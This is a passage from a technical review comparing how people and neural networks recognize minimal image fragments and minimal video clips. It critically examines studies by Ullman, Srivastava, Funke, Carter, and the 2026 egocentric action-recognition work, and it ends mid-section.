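Nobody saw both fragments of a pair, so the experiment could not show directly that any one person lost the ability, but the recognition rates allow an estimate. If 93 percent of people recognize the larger fragment and only 3 percent recognize the smaller one, at least 90 percent would recognize the larger but not the smaller, provided that the two groups of viewers are alike. Saying that "everybody" loses the ability is therefore only a slight exaggeration for that pair. The average gap of 0.57 implies a minimum of only 57 percent, and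 selection inflates that figure.

Agreement between viewers is also poor evidence that recognition is hardwired. Nearly all of them will have spent years seeing suits and pictures of horses, so shared experience could explain their agreement equally well. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter would need to test viewers with different experience, such as people who had seldom seen a necktie.

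### What people see inside a minimal image

People can identify many parts of an object in a minimal image, even though the image looks crude. Ben-Yosef and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers label the parts they could see, and found an average of eight parts per minimal image that different people labelled consistently. In the horse's head, people identified the ear, eye, mouth and neck, and the outline of the mane. The horse's eye may take up only one or two pixels, according to *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017), a shorter paper by the same three researchers.

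When people had unlimited time, those who recognized a minimal image could also name its parts. After the next reduction, most people could do neither. Ben-Yosef and colleagues think finding the parts helps people recognize the object. In their account, the visual system first uses the image to form a candidate, such as a horse's head, then checks whether the expected parts are present and correctly arranged. If the crop removes an important part or breaks the link between two parts, the check fails and the viewer no longer recognizes the object.

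The labels alone fit a simpler account equally well. A person who has already recognized a horse's head can work out which dark dot must be the eye, so naming the parts may result from recognition without contributing to it. Ben-Yosef and colleagues reply that everything in a minimal image is crucial by definition, so all the parts must contribute.

A minimal image may still contain parts that people don't need for recognition. The definition requires only that people stop recognizing the image after any of five particular reductions, which are four crops and a blur. If each crop takes 20 percent off the width and the height, all four crops keep the block in the middle, which measures 60 percent of the fragment in each direction. The search blurs this block but never removes it, so parts of it could be unnecessary. Most of a strip along the edge could also be unnecessary, if the strip contained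 one thing that people needed.

Ben-Yosef and colleagues have better evidence from experiments that changed one feature at a time. To find candidate features, they compared minimal images with their sub-minimal images and listed what had disappeared. In the suit, the crop had removed the left edge of the tie. In a horse's head, two lines around the muzzle no longer joined. They kept a difference only if it recurred in at least three other pairs and improved a computer program they had built to locate the parts.

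The program looked for points, outlines and regions, and chose the arrangement that best fitted what it had learned from labelled examples. Its score was the overlap between its labels and a person's, where 1 is a perfect match. With only simple information about appearance and position, the program averaged 0.48. Adding relations, such as whether two lines were parallel or could be joined smoothly, raised this to 0.62. The overlap between two people's labels was 0.78. Although the relations helped the program find the parts, people may not use the same ones.

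The researchers then removed individual relations and tested people again. In some tests, they redrew the fragment as a sketch or in a few shades of grey, checked that people still recognized it, and then changed one property of the drawing. In others, they recoloured up to four pixels of the original fragment to match neighbouring pixels.

| Property removed | Recognition with it | Recognition without it |
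|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend in the outline of a tie | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Straightness of outlines | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| A point enclosed by outlines | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Matching shade in two regions | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| A dark point | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| A bright point | 0.58 | 0.19 |

The last two rows come from the recoloured fragments. In a fragment of 15 by 15 samples, four pixels are less than 2 percent of the content, so people can't have failed simply because they had less to look at. This also answers the doubt about the 36 percent crop, because even a tiny change can cut recognition by more than half. But these are chosen examples, and the shorter paper reports significant drops for many of the relations tested, which implies that some made little difference.

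These experiments show that people need particular details and arrangements to recognize the fragments. They are weaker evidence for a separate checking stage. An observer who compared the whole fragment with a stored template in a single step could also fail when the eye disappeared, if the template gave the eye's few pixels a large weight.

According to Ullman's slides, people recognized 44 percent of minimal images shown for a fifth of a second. They recognized only 20 percent when a second pattern immediately replaced the image, which interrupts the viewer's processing of it. They recognized 58 percent after a one-second view with no second pattern, and 68 percent when they could look for as long as they liked. People can often recognize a complete picture from a brief glimpse, so Ullman argues that minimal images require more than the fast first pass through the visual system.

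The extra time could come from a second stage that checks the parts, but people might also need longer to gather weak evidence from a blurred picture or to move their eyes around it. A different group of people did each version of the test, and some groups had as few as 16 people, so the large difference between 20 and 68 percent is more trustworthy than the small steps in between. An experimenter could test the two-stage account more directly by comparing minimal images with complete pictures that are equally hard to recognize for some other reason, such as low contrast. If both took equally long, the delay would have more to do with difficulty than with checking parts.

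### Differences from Bubbles

In the search for minimal images, people always see one connected rectangle of the image, unlike in Bubbles. The search finds the boundary between fragments that most people recognize and slightly smaller ones that most don't, whereas Bubbles produces a graded map.

The search is better at showing that people need a combination of parts. The invented observer who needs both the eyes and the mouth would fail whenever a crop removed one of them, so every minimal image would contain both. The invented observer who needs only one of them would have some minimal images with only the eyes and others with only the mouth.

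The rectangle is a disadvantage when the parts people need are far apart. If people needed both an eagle's beak and its talons, the search would have to keep everything between them. The minimal image would be most of the bird, perhaps at low resolution, and it wouldn't show that people didn't need the wings. Bubbles can reveal the beak and talons together while covering the rest.

Viewers also get more help in a Bubbles experiment than in the search for minimal images. The participants in the Glasgow face experiment already knew the photographs. Bubbles also leave each visible patch in its usual place, so a dark smudge high on the left of a face is probably an eye. People in the search saw each object once, without having studied the pictures, and nothing showed where the enlarged fragment had come from. They may have needed to see more of the picture than an experienced participant would.

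The search also requires many answers, nearly 10,700 per picture if every fragment had 30 viewers, compared with 900 trials per photograph in the Bubbles experiment by Muzellec and colleagues. An error on one fragment can also affect which fragments are tested later, whereas one unlucky trial in Bubbles has almost no effect on the map. If 55 percent of people can recognize a fragment, there is about a 23 percent chance that fewer than half of its 30 viewers will. When that happens, the search discards the fragment and never tests the smaller versions made from it, unless another branch reaches them.

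Murray and Gold's worry that people change what they use when most of a picture is missing also applies here. Ullman and colleagues note that the features they found matter so much only in minimal images, because a whole picture contains other evidence that can replace them. A single picture contains about seventeen minimal images, but a person looking at the whole object may rely on only one or two of them, and the search doesn't show which.

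## Searching for the smallest fragment a network can recognize

Ullman and colleagues also gave computer models the fragments that their human viewers had selected. Some models imitated the brain's visual system and others were deep neural networks, and all had learned from example images. The study came out in February 2016, so even its newest networks are now old. Funke and colleagues quote average drops in recognition from the minimal to the sub-minimal image of 0.71 (plus or minus 0.05) for people and 0.14 (plus or minus 0.24) for the models. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the models did not use.

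The small gap is stronger support for this because the models also recognized the minimal images less well than people did. A model that recognized both fragments would have a small gap too, but it would be doing better than people. Most viewers could name the object in each minimal image, so the pixels the models received contained enough information. Unfamiliarity with small, blurred crops doesn't fully explain the failure, since Srivastava and colleagues note that deep networks did badly on human minimal images even after training on them. On this reading, the models could not use details that people need, such as the edge of a tie or the join between two lines around a horse's muzzle.

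The claim that the models were less sensitive than people to small changes is less secure, because the researchers chose the fragments based on people's answers. Funke and colleagues learned from correspondence about the study that the averages covered only minimal images that more than 65 percent of people recognized and sub-minimal images that fewer than 20 percent recognized. This selection probably explains why the human gap of 0.71 is larger than the 0.57 from the whole search. It also guaranteed a human gap of at least 0.45 on these pairs but set no minimum for the models' gap.

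An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an experimenter cuts a picture down in ten steps, and every observer recognizes it perfectly up to some step and not at all afterwards. If people fail at the sixth step, the pair consists of the versions just before and after it. A network that fails at the eighth step recognizes both versions, and one that fails at the third recognizes neither. Both networks have a gap of zero on this pair, although their recognition drops as suddenly as people's. If a network's drop is equally likely to come at any of the ten steps, it will coincide with people's in one picture out of ten, and the network's average gap will be 0.1.

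A network whose confidence fell by 0.1 at every step would have an average gap of 0.1. The models' average gap of 0.14 is therefore consistent with either a gradual decline or sudden failures at other points. To distinguish between the two, an experimenter has to search for the points where the network itself fails.

### Testing every square region of a photograph

Srivastava and colleagues ran such a search on three classifiers, VGG-16, Inception and ResNet, using 500 photographs from ImageNet. Because a computer can test far more fragments than people can, they tested every square region of a given size instead of using a branching search. They resized each region to suit the network and recorded whether the correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels. The search took about five minutes per photograph on eight graphics processors.

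They then compared each region with nearly identical ones. They call a region a fragile recognition image if a tiny change flips the network from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The tiny change is either a shift of the square by one pixel or a reduction of its side by two pixels. Since the square can shift in several directions, and can shrink to several positions within its old borders, there are four kinds:

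| Change | At least one version of the change flips the network | Every version flips the network |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | Loose shift | Strict shift |
| Shrink by two pixels | Loose shrink | Strict shrink |

The strict shrink kind comes closest to a human minimal image, provided that the network classifies the larger region correctly. With squares a fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side, about 0.4 percent of regions were of this kind for ResNet, the most fragile of the three networks, and almost 8 percent were of the loose shrink kind. With squares four-fifths as wide as the shorter side, almost 2 percent were still of the loose kind.

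Some fragile regions are inevitable, because a square that slides from an eagle to empty sky must eventually stop showing enough of the eagle to recognize. Suppose the photograph is 500 by 375 pixels and the square is 75 pixels wide, which allows about 127,500 positions. If the network were right throughout one block of 150 by 150 positions and wrong everywhere else, only the roughly 1,200 positions just inside and just outside the block's edge would be fragile, or about 1 percent of the total. The figure for shrinking would be similar, since shrinking the square by two pixels moves its centre by at most one pixel in each direction. ResNet's 8 percent therefore suggests that right and wrong answers alternate over much of the photograph.

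Counting flips can exaggerate the problem, because the correct label may only have moved from fifth place to sixth. But Srivastava and colleagues mapped the networks' confidence too, and often found sharp drops between regions one or two pixels apart. They got the same results with squares that were already the size the network needed, which ruled out resizing as the cause.

Another possible cause was that networks can change their answer when an object moves slightly within a picture, as earlier studies had found. A pooling layer reduces this problem by keeping only the strongest response to a feature within an area, regardless of the feature's exact position there. Srivastava and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and enlarged the pooling area until it covered the whole image. When they moved a 12-pixel picture across a black background, the share of one-pixel moves that changed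 the network's label fell from 75 percent to 10 percent. When they moved a 12-pixel window across the picture, about 65 percent of regions remained fragile. Moving a window removes a row of pixels at one edge and adds one at the other, so it changes the evidence as well as its position.

In a test of whether people are sensitive to the same changes as the networks, separate groups of 20 people saw the two versions of 40 random shrink pairs. The networks' confidence differed by 56 percentage points on average between the two versions, while people's success rates differed by 14.5 points.

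Even 14.5 points may overstate people's sensitivity. The paper doesn't specify whether the average counts every difference as positive or lets differences in opposite directions cancel out. If it counts every difference as positive, most of the human difference could be chance, because groups of 20 would differ by about 12.5 points on average even if the true success rate were 50 percent for both versions. If opposite differences cancel out, chance would typically contribute only about 2.5 points, and people really did do somewhat worse on the version that the network got wrong.

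People also had an easier task because they chose among ten broad labels, such as "dog" and "boat", while the networks chose among a thousand narrower ones. A person who could see only that the animal was a dog would be right both times, but a network that lost the evidence for the breed would be wrong.

Six pictures from the human search were also used to compare people and the network directly. At the same region size, each picture contained an average of 13.4 minimal images for the network and 5.3 for people. In every picture, the area covered by both sets was less than 6 percent of the area covered by at least one of them. People's minimal images were centred on meaningful parts, such as the eagle's head and wing, while the network's contained mostly background.

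The difference in number is partly due to the search method. The human search tried about 355 fragments per picture across all sizes, always cropping towards a corner, whereas the network search tried every position. The overlap figure is also hard to interpret. If the maps mark only the centre of each fragment, two fragments one pixel apart count as not overlapping, and the overlap could not exceed about 40 percent because one set has 5.3 centres and the other has 13.4. It would help to know how much the minimal images of two different networks overlap. If that figure were also below 6 percent, we could learn little about people in particular from the result.

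### A human-style search on one network

Funke and colleagues tested a network using nearly the same procedure as for people. They chose BagNet-33, which had found the loose ends of short lines in their contour experiment, because it can directly process images as small as 33 by 33 pixels.

In an ordinary convolutional network, each layer combines neighbouring responses from the layer before, so units near the end respond to a large part of the picture. BagNet-33 is a version of ResNet-50 in which 1 by 1 filters replace most of the 3 by 3 filters, so no unit responds to an area larger than 33 by 33 pixels. The network scores patches of this size and combines the scores, so it can't detect whether a beak and a talon are in the right arrangement if no patch contains both.

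The search began with a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. At each step the researchers made the same five reductions as in the human search and kept the version for which the network's confidence in the correct label was highest. They stopped when this confidence was below 0.5 for every version. Unlike the human search, this one followed only one path through each picture.

The gap in confidence between a minimal image and its best sub-minimal image averaged 0.99, even though comparing with the best one gives a smaller gap than comparing with the worst. For a picture of glasses, confidence fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

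That average comes from only three of the ten original pictures. One of the others, a picture of an eye, had no suitable ImageNet label, and BagNet-33 didn't reach the starting criterion on the remaining six. The researchers attributed this partly to the labels. For the horse, they accepted only "sorrel" and "horse cart", so any confidence the network gave to other labels counted against it. They also searched 1,000 ImageNet photographs, found minimal images in about 60 percent of them, and again measured a large gap. The gap was similar when they counted each accepted label separately, and when they allowed crops at every one-pixel offset instead of only at the corners.

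BagNet-33's narrow view is unlikely to be the main reason for the sudden drops, since the three networks with fragile recognition images had no such limit. Even networks with a wider view may mostly use small features. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* also searched for networks' minimal images, and found that widening the view beyond 47 by 47 pixels had a limited effect on performance, even on the Sketchy dataset, whose pictures contain little texture. The features the networks needed covered at most 4 to 5 percent of the image.

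Funke and colleagues argue that the 2016 comparison did not test people and models under equal conditions, because it tested both on fragments where people were known to fail. By the same reasoning, people's small gap on network-selected fragments would imply that people lack features critical for recognition, which nobody would accept. In their view, people and networks both fail suddenly when a fragment becomes too small, but on different fragments.

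This refutes the claim that networks lack people's sensitivity to small changes. It also weakens the case for calling the features people use in these fragments "critical", since a classifier can recognize most photographs without them. But it doesn't show that people and networks use the same evidence, and Funke and colleagues accept that the precise features differ. It also doesn't explain why the 2016 models failed on minimal images that most people could recognize.

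### The same classifier on both kinds of fragment

The two gaps for networks, 0.14 and 0.99, come from different networks and different definitions, so the choice of fragments may not account for the whole difference. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, 2020) tested one kind of classifier on both kinds of fragment. The classifier cuts a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels into overlapping patches, scores each patch for ten labels, and outputs the label with the highest score in any patch. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum trained sixteen versions, each with a different patch width, from 2 to 32 pixels.

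A patch counted as a minimal image if the classifier's confidence was above 0.5 for the patch but below 0.5 for all nine possible sub-patches two pixels narrower and shorter. Pictures contained an average of 51.5 minimal images each, or 20.6 after removing patches that differed only by a one-pixel shift. Confidence fell by an average of 0.64 between a minimal image and its highest-confidence sub-patch.

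They then took the human minimal images for two of the original pictures, an airplane and a bird, and cropped each by about 19 percent of its width and height in 49 different positions. Confidence fell by an average of only 0.11 from the human minimal image to the best of these crops, and never by more than 0.3, even though they repeated the test with all sixteen versions of the classifier and kept the largest drop. The comparison uses only two pictures, and they had to estimate the positions of the human fragments by hand from the published paper. But both tests used the same type of classifier and the best crop, so neither choice can explain the difference between 0.64 and 0.11.

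The table arranges the measured gaps by who selected the fragments and who was tested on them.

| | Gap for people | Gap for networks or other models |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments that people selected | 0.71 (Ullman and colleagues) | 0.14 (Ullman and colleagues); 0.11 (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum) |
| Fragments that a network selected | 0.145 (Srivastava and colleagues) | 0.56 (Srivastava and colleagues); 0.64 (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum); 0.99 (Funke and colleagues) |

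In every case, the gap is large when the observer helped select the fragments and small when another kind of observer did. The invented example predicts this pattern for observers that all fail suddenly but at different points.

The gap sizes are not comparable across cells. The networks range from the models of 2016 to a classifier with ten labels. The human search removed 20 percent at each step, while the fragile recognition images changed by two pixels, less than 3 percent of the width of a 75-pixel square. The 0.71 figure is based on the worst sub-minimal image, while 0.64, 0.11 and 0.99 are based on the best one, and 0.56 and 0.145 come from random pairs. The cell for people on network-selected fragments contains only one experiment, with 40 pairs.

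A small gap in the table can mean that the observer recognized both fragments or neither. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum suspect that their classifier recognized both. It chose among only ten labels, whereas people could name any object, so a fragment too small for people might still be enough for the classifier. In 2016, by contrast, the models had trouble even with the minimal images. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's paper reports only the drops in confidence on the human fragments, not the confidence scores themselves, which would show whether the classifier recognized both.

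They also think the small number of labels explains why people can't recognize most of the classifier's own minimal images. A patch of blue may be enough to separate an airplane from a frog, but not from everything else a person might name. If so, a network with more labels should need fragments that make more sense to people. Srivastava and colleagues found background fragments even though their networks had a thousand labels, which counts against this.

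### Confidence is not a share of people

The human figures in the table are drops in the share of people who answered correctly, while the figures for network-selected fragments in the other column are drops in a network's confidence. Both lie between 0 and 1. If 60 percent of 30 viewers recognize a fragment, 18 people gave the right answer. A classifier gives the same answer to a fragment every time, so its success rate on that fragment is either 0 or 1, whatever its confidence.

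Confidence also depends on the scale of a network's scores, which has no effect on its answers. Suppose a network has only two labels, and its score for "eagle" is 5.3 higher than its score for "teapot" on a minimal image and 5.3 lower on the sub-minimal image. The usual conversion from scores to confidence gives 0.995 and 0.005 for "eagle", a gap of 0.99. If every score is a tenth as large, the network still answers "eagle" and then "teapot", but its confidence in "eagle" is 0.63 and 0.37, a gap of 0.26. Funke and colleagues mention that deep networks tend to be overconfident, which in this example means that their scores are too far apart. Funke and colleagues' gap of 0.99 shows that the network changed its answer, but overconfidence could account for much of its size.

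A network can also assign high confidence to a label with little evidence, because confidence depends on how the labels' scores compare with each other. If a nearly blank patch produces very low scores for every label, the label with the highest score can still receive high confidence. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum ran into this problem with small patches and dealt with it by comparing the correct label's score with the score that the best wrong label typically reaches somewhere in a whole picture.

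The share of separately trained networks that recognize a fragment would be a closer counterpart to the share of people who recognize it. The human search pooled answers from many viewers, so one person's peculiarities had little influence. Each network search relied on a single network, so the fragments it found may reflect peculiarities of that network.

### Pixels that mean nothing to people

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, measured how well such evidence transfers to other networks. They reduced pictures to sets of pixels that need not be connected, rather than to rectangular crops. Starting from a whole picture, their program repeatedly replaced one pixel with the average colour of the dataset, each time choosing the pixel whose loss lowered the network's confidence least. The pixels that remain just before confidence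 falls below a threshold form a sufficient input subset, which is minimal in much the same sense as a minimal image.

Removing all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture in this way takes about 525,000 runs of the network, so no one could run this search on human viewers.

On average, a network needed less than 5 percent of a CIFAR-10 picture to reach 99 percent confidence. Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5 percent of each picture, about 51 pixels, and tested several observers on what remained. The table gives the results for a ResNet18 network and for people, who classified 100 of the reduced pictures.

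| What the observer saw | Observer | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | ResNet18 | 95 |
| Whole picture | People | About 94 |
| 5 percent of pixels, chosen using one ResNet18 | The same ResNet18 | 94.8 |
| 5 percent of pixels, chosen using one ResNet18 | Another ResNet18 with the same training | 25.8 |
| 5 percent of pixels, chosen using one of three networks | People | 19.2 |
| 5 percent of pixels, chosen at random | ResNet18 | 10 |

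Guessing among ten labels gives 10 percent accuracy. Carter and colleagues suggest that people scored above this because of colours, since a few blue pixels make "ship" or "airplane" more likely. They use the term overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a label in pixels that mean nothing to people.

The second ResNet18 was trained on the same pictures as the first and differed only in the random numbers it started from. Yet its accuracy was only 25.8 percent, compared with 94.8 percent for the first network and 19.2 percent for people. Two networks of other designs scored 27.5 and 29.2 percent. Most of the gap between the first network and people therefore also separates the first network from the other networks. People's failure on one network's evidence does not by itself show that people and networks in general use different evidence.

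Carter and colleagues argue that the pixels are genuine signs of the label, not quirks of one network. In support, they report that new ResNet18 networks trained only on the reduced pictures were right about 95 percent of the time on reduced test pictures, almost as often as networks trained on whole ones. Accuracy was also good when the pixels came from a network of a different design.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the positions of the remaining pixels may reveal the label. The program chose which pixels to keep so that they supported the first network's predicted label, which was correct for about 95 percent of the test pictures. If the program tends to keep different positions for ships than for frogs, a new network could learn to predict the label from the pattern of gaps and ignore the colours. This would also explain why the new networks were about as accurate as the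 first one. An experimenter could check by painting all the remaining pixels white and training a network on those pictures. If that network were still accurate, it would show that the positions reveal the label.

Training on randomly chosen pixels avoids this problem, because random positions contain no information about the label. Carter and colleagues trained and tested networks on a random 5 percent of the pixels, and the networks were right about half the time. A few scattered pixels therefore contain far more information than people seem to get from them, though people had no training on such pictures.

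Removing pixels one by one is too slow for the larger photographs in ImageNet, so the researchers removed many at a time, using the network's gradients to estimate the effect of every pixel at once. On average, about 9 percent of a photograph was enough for Inception to be at least 90 percent confident. In one photograph of a pizza, most of the remaining pixels showed the plate and the table. The pixels kept for a giant panda included bamboo, and those kept for a traffic light were in the sky.

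Carter and colleagues conclude that Inception relies heavily on backgrounds, because its sufficient pixels lay mostly near the borders of the photographs. However, on CIFAR-10 the gradient method also picked pixels near the edges, whereas pixel-by-pixel removal had found a different set. Both sets were sufficient for the same networks, so the location of the remaining pixels depends partly on the removal method, and some of the border pixels in ImageNet may be due to the gradient method. Sufficiency also doesn't show that the network uses these pixels when the whole photograph is visible.

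Carter and colleagues averaged the outputs of five networks and found that this ensemble needed more pixels than its members did. They suggest that each member relies on different signals, so the ensemble becomes confident only when several of them are present. They interpret the larger pixel subsets as more meaningful evidence, because people recognized more of the pictures when more pixels remained.

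An ensemble is also more like a group of viewers than a single network is. A fairer version of the 2016 comparison would search for fragments that at least half of many separately trained networks recognize, and measure how much that share falls when the fragment is reduced one more step. The low transfer between networks suggests that these fragments would be larger than BagNet-33's, and they might make more sense to people. But connected crops may transfer better than scattered pixels, so the size of the change can't be predicted from the CIFAR-10 figures.

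### Vision-language models

All of these networks are image classifiers from 2020 or earlier. No published study appears to have used human minimal images from still pictures to test the vision-language models of 2025 or 2026, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. Ullman and colleagues' conclusion about the models of their time may or may not hold for these newer ones.

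Using a vision-language model instead of a classifier would remove some of the mismatches in the comparison with people. The model could name the object freely, as the human viewers did, so nobody would have to decide whether "sorrel" counts as a correct label for a horse. Its answers can also vary when the experimenter repeats the question, which gives a success rate instead of a confidence score. That rate would still describe one model answering many times, whereas the human rate describes many people each answering once. Each question would need a fresh conversation so that other versions of the picture couldn't influence the answer, just as each viewer in the human search saw only one version.

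The original fragments are a poor choice for such a test because they were published in 2016, and a model may have learned them along with their answers. New photographs would avoid this problem, but the experimenter would need thousands of new viewers to find the human minimal images. Running the search on the model would be much easier because a program could collect all the answers.

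## Minimal clips for recognizing actions in video

Experimenters can reduce a video in more ways than a picture. They can crop every frame to remove part of the scene, drop frames to remove moments, or reorder the frames, which changes only the order of events. The order is crucial for some actions. For example, a video of a hand opening a jar shows the hand closing it when played backwards.

Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman (2020), in *Minimal videos*, extended the search for minimal images to clips of people doing things such as rowing, mopping and playing the violin. They reduced each of 18 clips to two to five grey frames of 50 by 50 pixels, about half a second apart, and played them in a loop. At each step of the search, they made the same four crops and one blur as in the still-image search, plus versions with one frame missing. A clip passed if more than half of its 30 viewers named both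 the action and the object.

The search produced 20 minimal clips, each with two frames of about 20 by 20 pixels. On average, 71 percent of viewers recognized a minimal clip, 28 percent recognized a cropped or blurred version, and 16 percent recognized a single frame. To test whether single frames were harder to recognize only because they contained less image information, the researchers showed both frames side by side, without motion. Only 27 percent of viewers recognized the action, which was not significantly better than the 21 percent for the more recognizable frame alone. People therefore needed to see one frame change into the other.

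Of two networks trained on full-length videos, one classified none of the 20 minimal clips correctly and the other classified one correctly. The researchers then trained two more networks to detect rowing in tiny clips: C3D, whose filters span several frames, and VGG19, which processes each frame separately. They set a threshold for each network so that it accepted the same share of minimal clips as people recognized, then counted how many reduced clips it also accepted.

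| Reduction | Gap for people | Gap for C3D | Gap for VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped or blurred | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| One frame removed | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

C3D hardly distinguished minimal clips from cropped ones, but the test used only ten minimal clips, chosen because people's recognition dropped sharply when the clips were reduced. C3D's large gap between minimal clips and clips with a missing frame is also hard to interpret, because the researchers replaced the missing frame with noise and the network may have been reacting to that noise. They added the noise because C3D rejects any clip without motion.

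### Cropping first-person kitchen clips

*Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger search on videos from head-mounted cameras. The dataset, Epic-ReduAct, contains thousands of reduced versions of 36 kitchen clips averaging 2.35 seconds. The network MOFO had classified 18 of the original clips correctly with over 60 percent confidence. For the other 18, the "hard" clips, the correct label was not among its top five guesses.

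People had no such trouble with the hard clips. In *Seeing Just Enough*, Rybansky, Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues (2026) first had 136 people name the actions in 237 clips, then chose their 36 clips from the 96 that people named consistently. This selection favoured people before any cropping began.

The researchers first made four crops of each clip, one towards each corner, with each crop removing 40 percent of the frame. Later steps removed 30 percent of what was left, for up to seven levels of cropping. If these percentages refer to area, a clip cropped four times shows about a fifth of the original frame. The researchers cropped a clip further if at least half of its viewers recognized it. A clip counted as minimal if it met this threshold but none of its four crops did.

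About 20 people viewed each clip, and nobody saw two crops of the same video. To save trials, the researchers assumed that if viewers failed to recognize a crop, other people would not recognize any smaller crop inside it. They found 474 minimal clips. The 2026 comparison reports over 3,000 participants in its abstract and 4,360 in its methods section. *Seeing Just Enough* splits the 4,360 into 3,800 people for the cropping and 560 for a later test with scrambled clips.

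Participants typed one action and one object, using at most three words. A program compared each answer with a reference answer, the one most typical of what people had typed for the whole clip:

S = C − (0.375 × C_object)² + (1.375 × C_action)²

C is the similarity in meaning between the two whole answers, C_object is the similarity between their objects, and C_action is the similarity between their actions. An answer counted as correct if S exceeded 0.65. The formula gives the action the most weight, so "pouring water" scores closer to "pouring milk" than "opening milk" does. The program's language models could not reliably distinguish "open" from "close", so Rybansky and colleagues corrected such pairs by hand when building the reference answers.

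The comparison used Side4Video, a 2023 design that adds a small trainable network to a fixed image encoder. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues trained it on 67,179 other kitchen clips. It had to give the verb in the dataset's own label, which sometimes differed from people's reference answer. Among the 237 clips, the label and the reference answer were similar in meaning for 67 percent of the easy clips and 57 percent of the hard ones. The mismatch probably explains few of the failures on hard clips, because MOFO's answer matched people's reference answer in only 8 of the 128 hard clips.

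### Matching the model to human accuracy

People's accuracy on a clip is the share of viewers who got it right, while the model's is its confidence in the correct verb. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues use a separate confidence threshold for each class of action to make the two comparable:

1. Average people's recognition rates over the minimal clips in the class. For "put", this gives 59 percent.
2. Find the confidence that the model reaches on the same share of those clips. For "put", it is about 0.15.
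3. Keep only the minimal clips on which the model reaches this threshold.
4. Average the drop in confidence from these clips to their sub-minimal clips.

This procedure equates the model and people on the share of minimal clips that count as recognized, but its last step uses raw confidence again. A confidence of 0.15 can drop by at most 15 points, while a recognition rate of 59 percent can drop by 59. If the model's confidence fell from 0.15 to 0.03, it would drop by 80 percent, but the gap would be only 12 points. A fall in people's recognition from 59 to 24 percent would be proportionally smaller, but the gap would be 35 points. Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman avoided this problem by counting how many reduced clips still passed the threshold.

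*Human vs. Machine Minds* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team on the same cropped clips, defined the gap by counting clips. In every class with a sizeable gap, its results for the model are in the opposite direction to those in the 2026 paper. For "take", for example, it lists improvements of 19 points on easy clips and 9 on hard ones, while the 2026 paper reports a drop of 15. The 2025 paper's worked example for "take" on hard clips also gives a drop of 23 points, although its table lists an improvement. A reversed sign in the 2025 table would explain why the directions differ, so the paper's claim that cropping helped the model recognize "take" is doubtful.

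The 2026 gaps, rounded to whole percentage points, are below. A negative number means that the observer did better on the reduced clips.

| Action | People, cropping | Model, cropping | People, scrambling | Model, scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close | 43 | −2 | 32 | 4 |
| cut | 37 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| hang | 41 | 0 | 36 | −2 |
| insert | 40 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| open | 38 | 5 | 24 | 14 |
| peel | 38 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
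| pour | 32 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| put | 35 | −1 | 24 | 10 |
| remove | 31 | 6 | 20 | −3 |
| serve | 43 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| take | 39 | 15 | 27 | 16 |
| turn-off | 39 | 5 | 36 | 6 |
| turn-on | 31 | 19 | 15 | 19 |
| wash | 32 | 3 | 14 | −8 |

Cropping lowered people's scores by 31 to 43 points, while the model's results ranged from a gain of 2 to a loss of 19. Only two of the model's 14 gaps are negative, although Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues describe them as predominantly negative. Cropping did sometimes help the model, changing its answer from wrong to right 257 times over all the crops, but it changed the answer from right to wrong 866 times.

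### Scrambling the order of events

To scramble a minimal clip, the researchers cut it into five blocks of about equal length and shuffled them. The first block could not stay first, the last had to move somewhere in the middle, and no two neighbouring blocks could stay together. For example, the blocks could run in the order 3, 5, 1, 4, 2. The scrambled clip kept everything in each frame and the movement within each block.

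After scrambling, fewer than half of viewers recognized 345 of the 474 minimal clips, or 73 percent. Chance accounts for some of these failures, because many minimal clips had only just passed the criterion. If a clip's true recognition rate is 55 percent, about a quarter of 20-viewer groups will fall below half even if scrambling has no effect. Showing the unscrambled clips to new viewers as well would reveal how many failures were due to scrambling.

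For people, the average gap was 25 points for scrambling and 37 for cropping. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues conclude that people depend more on spatial information than on the order of events. But a cropped clip counted as sub-minimal only if people failed to recognize it, whereas the scrambling average included every scrambled clip, even the 129 that people still recognized. This difference in selection alone would make scrambling look less harmful.

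The model correctly identified only 48 of the scrambled clips. The paper's summary table lists its average gap as −0.038, which would mean that scrambling slightly helped it. But the paper also reports a drop of about 5 points for 406 clips and a gain of about 3 points for the other 68. That is an average drop of 3.9 points, so the minus sign in the table is probably a mistake.

The larger group contains actions that change something from one state to another, such as opening, pouring and taking. The smaller group contains washing, cutting and peeling, which repeat similar movements. Scrambling raised the model's confidence on 26 percent of clips in the first group and 60 percent in the second. For people, the figures were 5 and 12 percent. When the researchers averaged the results for each of the 36 original videos, the difference between the groups remained significant for the model (p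 = 0.001) but not for people (p = 0.06). Because the researchers formed the groups after looking at the results, both p-values look stronger than they are. Any increase in confidence counted, however small, so when confidence is close to zero, about half the clips could show an increase by chance.

Scrambling also affects people and the model differently. People can still see continuous movement within each block. The model receives only eight evenly spaced frames, one or two per block, so it gets almost no continuous movement even from an unscrambled clip. A small change in its confidence is therefore weak evidence about how a network with access to more of the motion would respond.

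### Hands, handled objects and context

Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues outlined the hand performing the action, the object it handled and the other objects in the scene, then measured how much of each remained visible after every crop.

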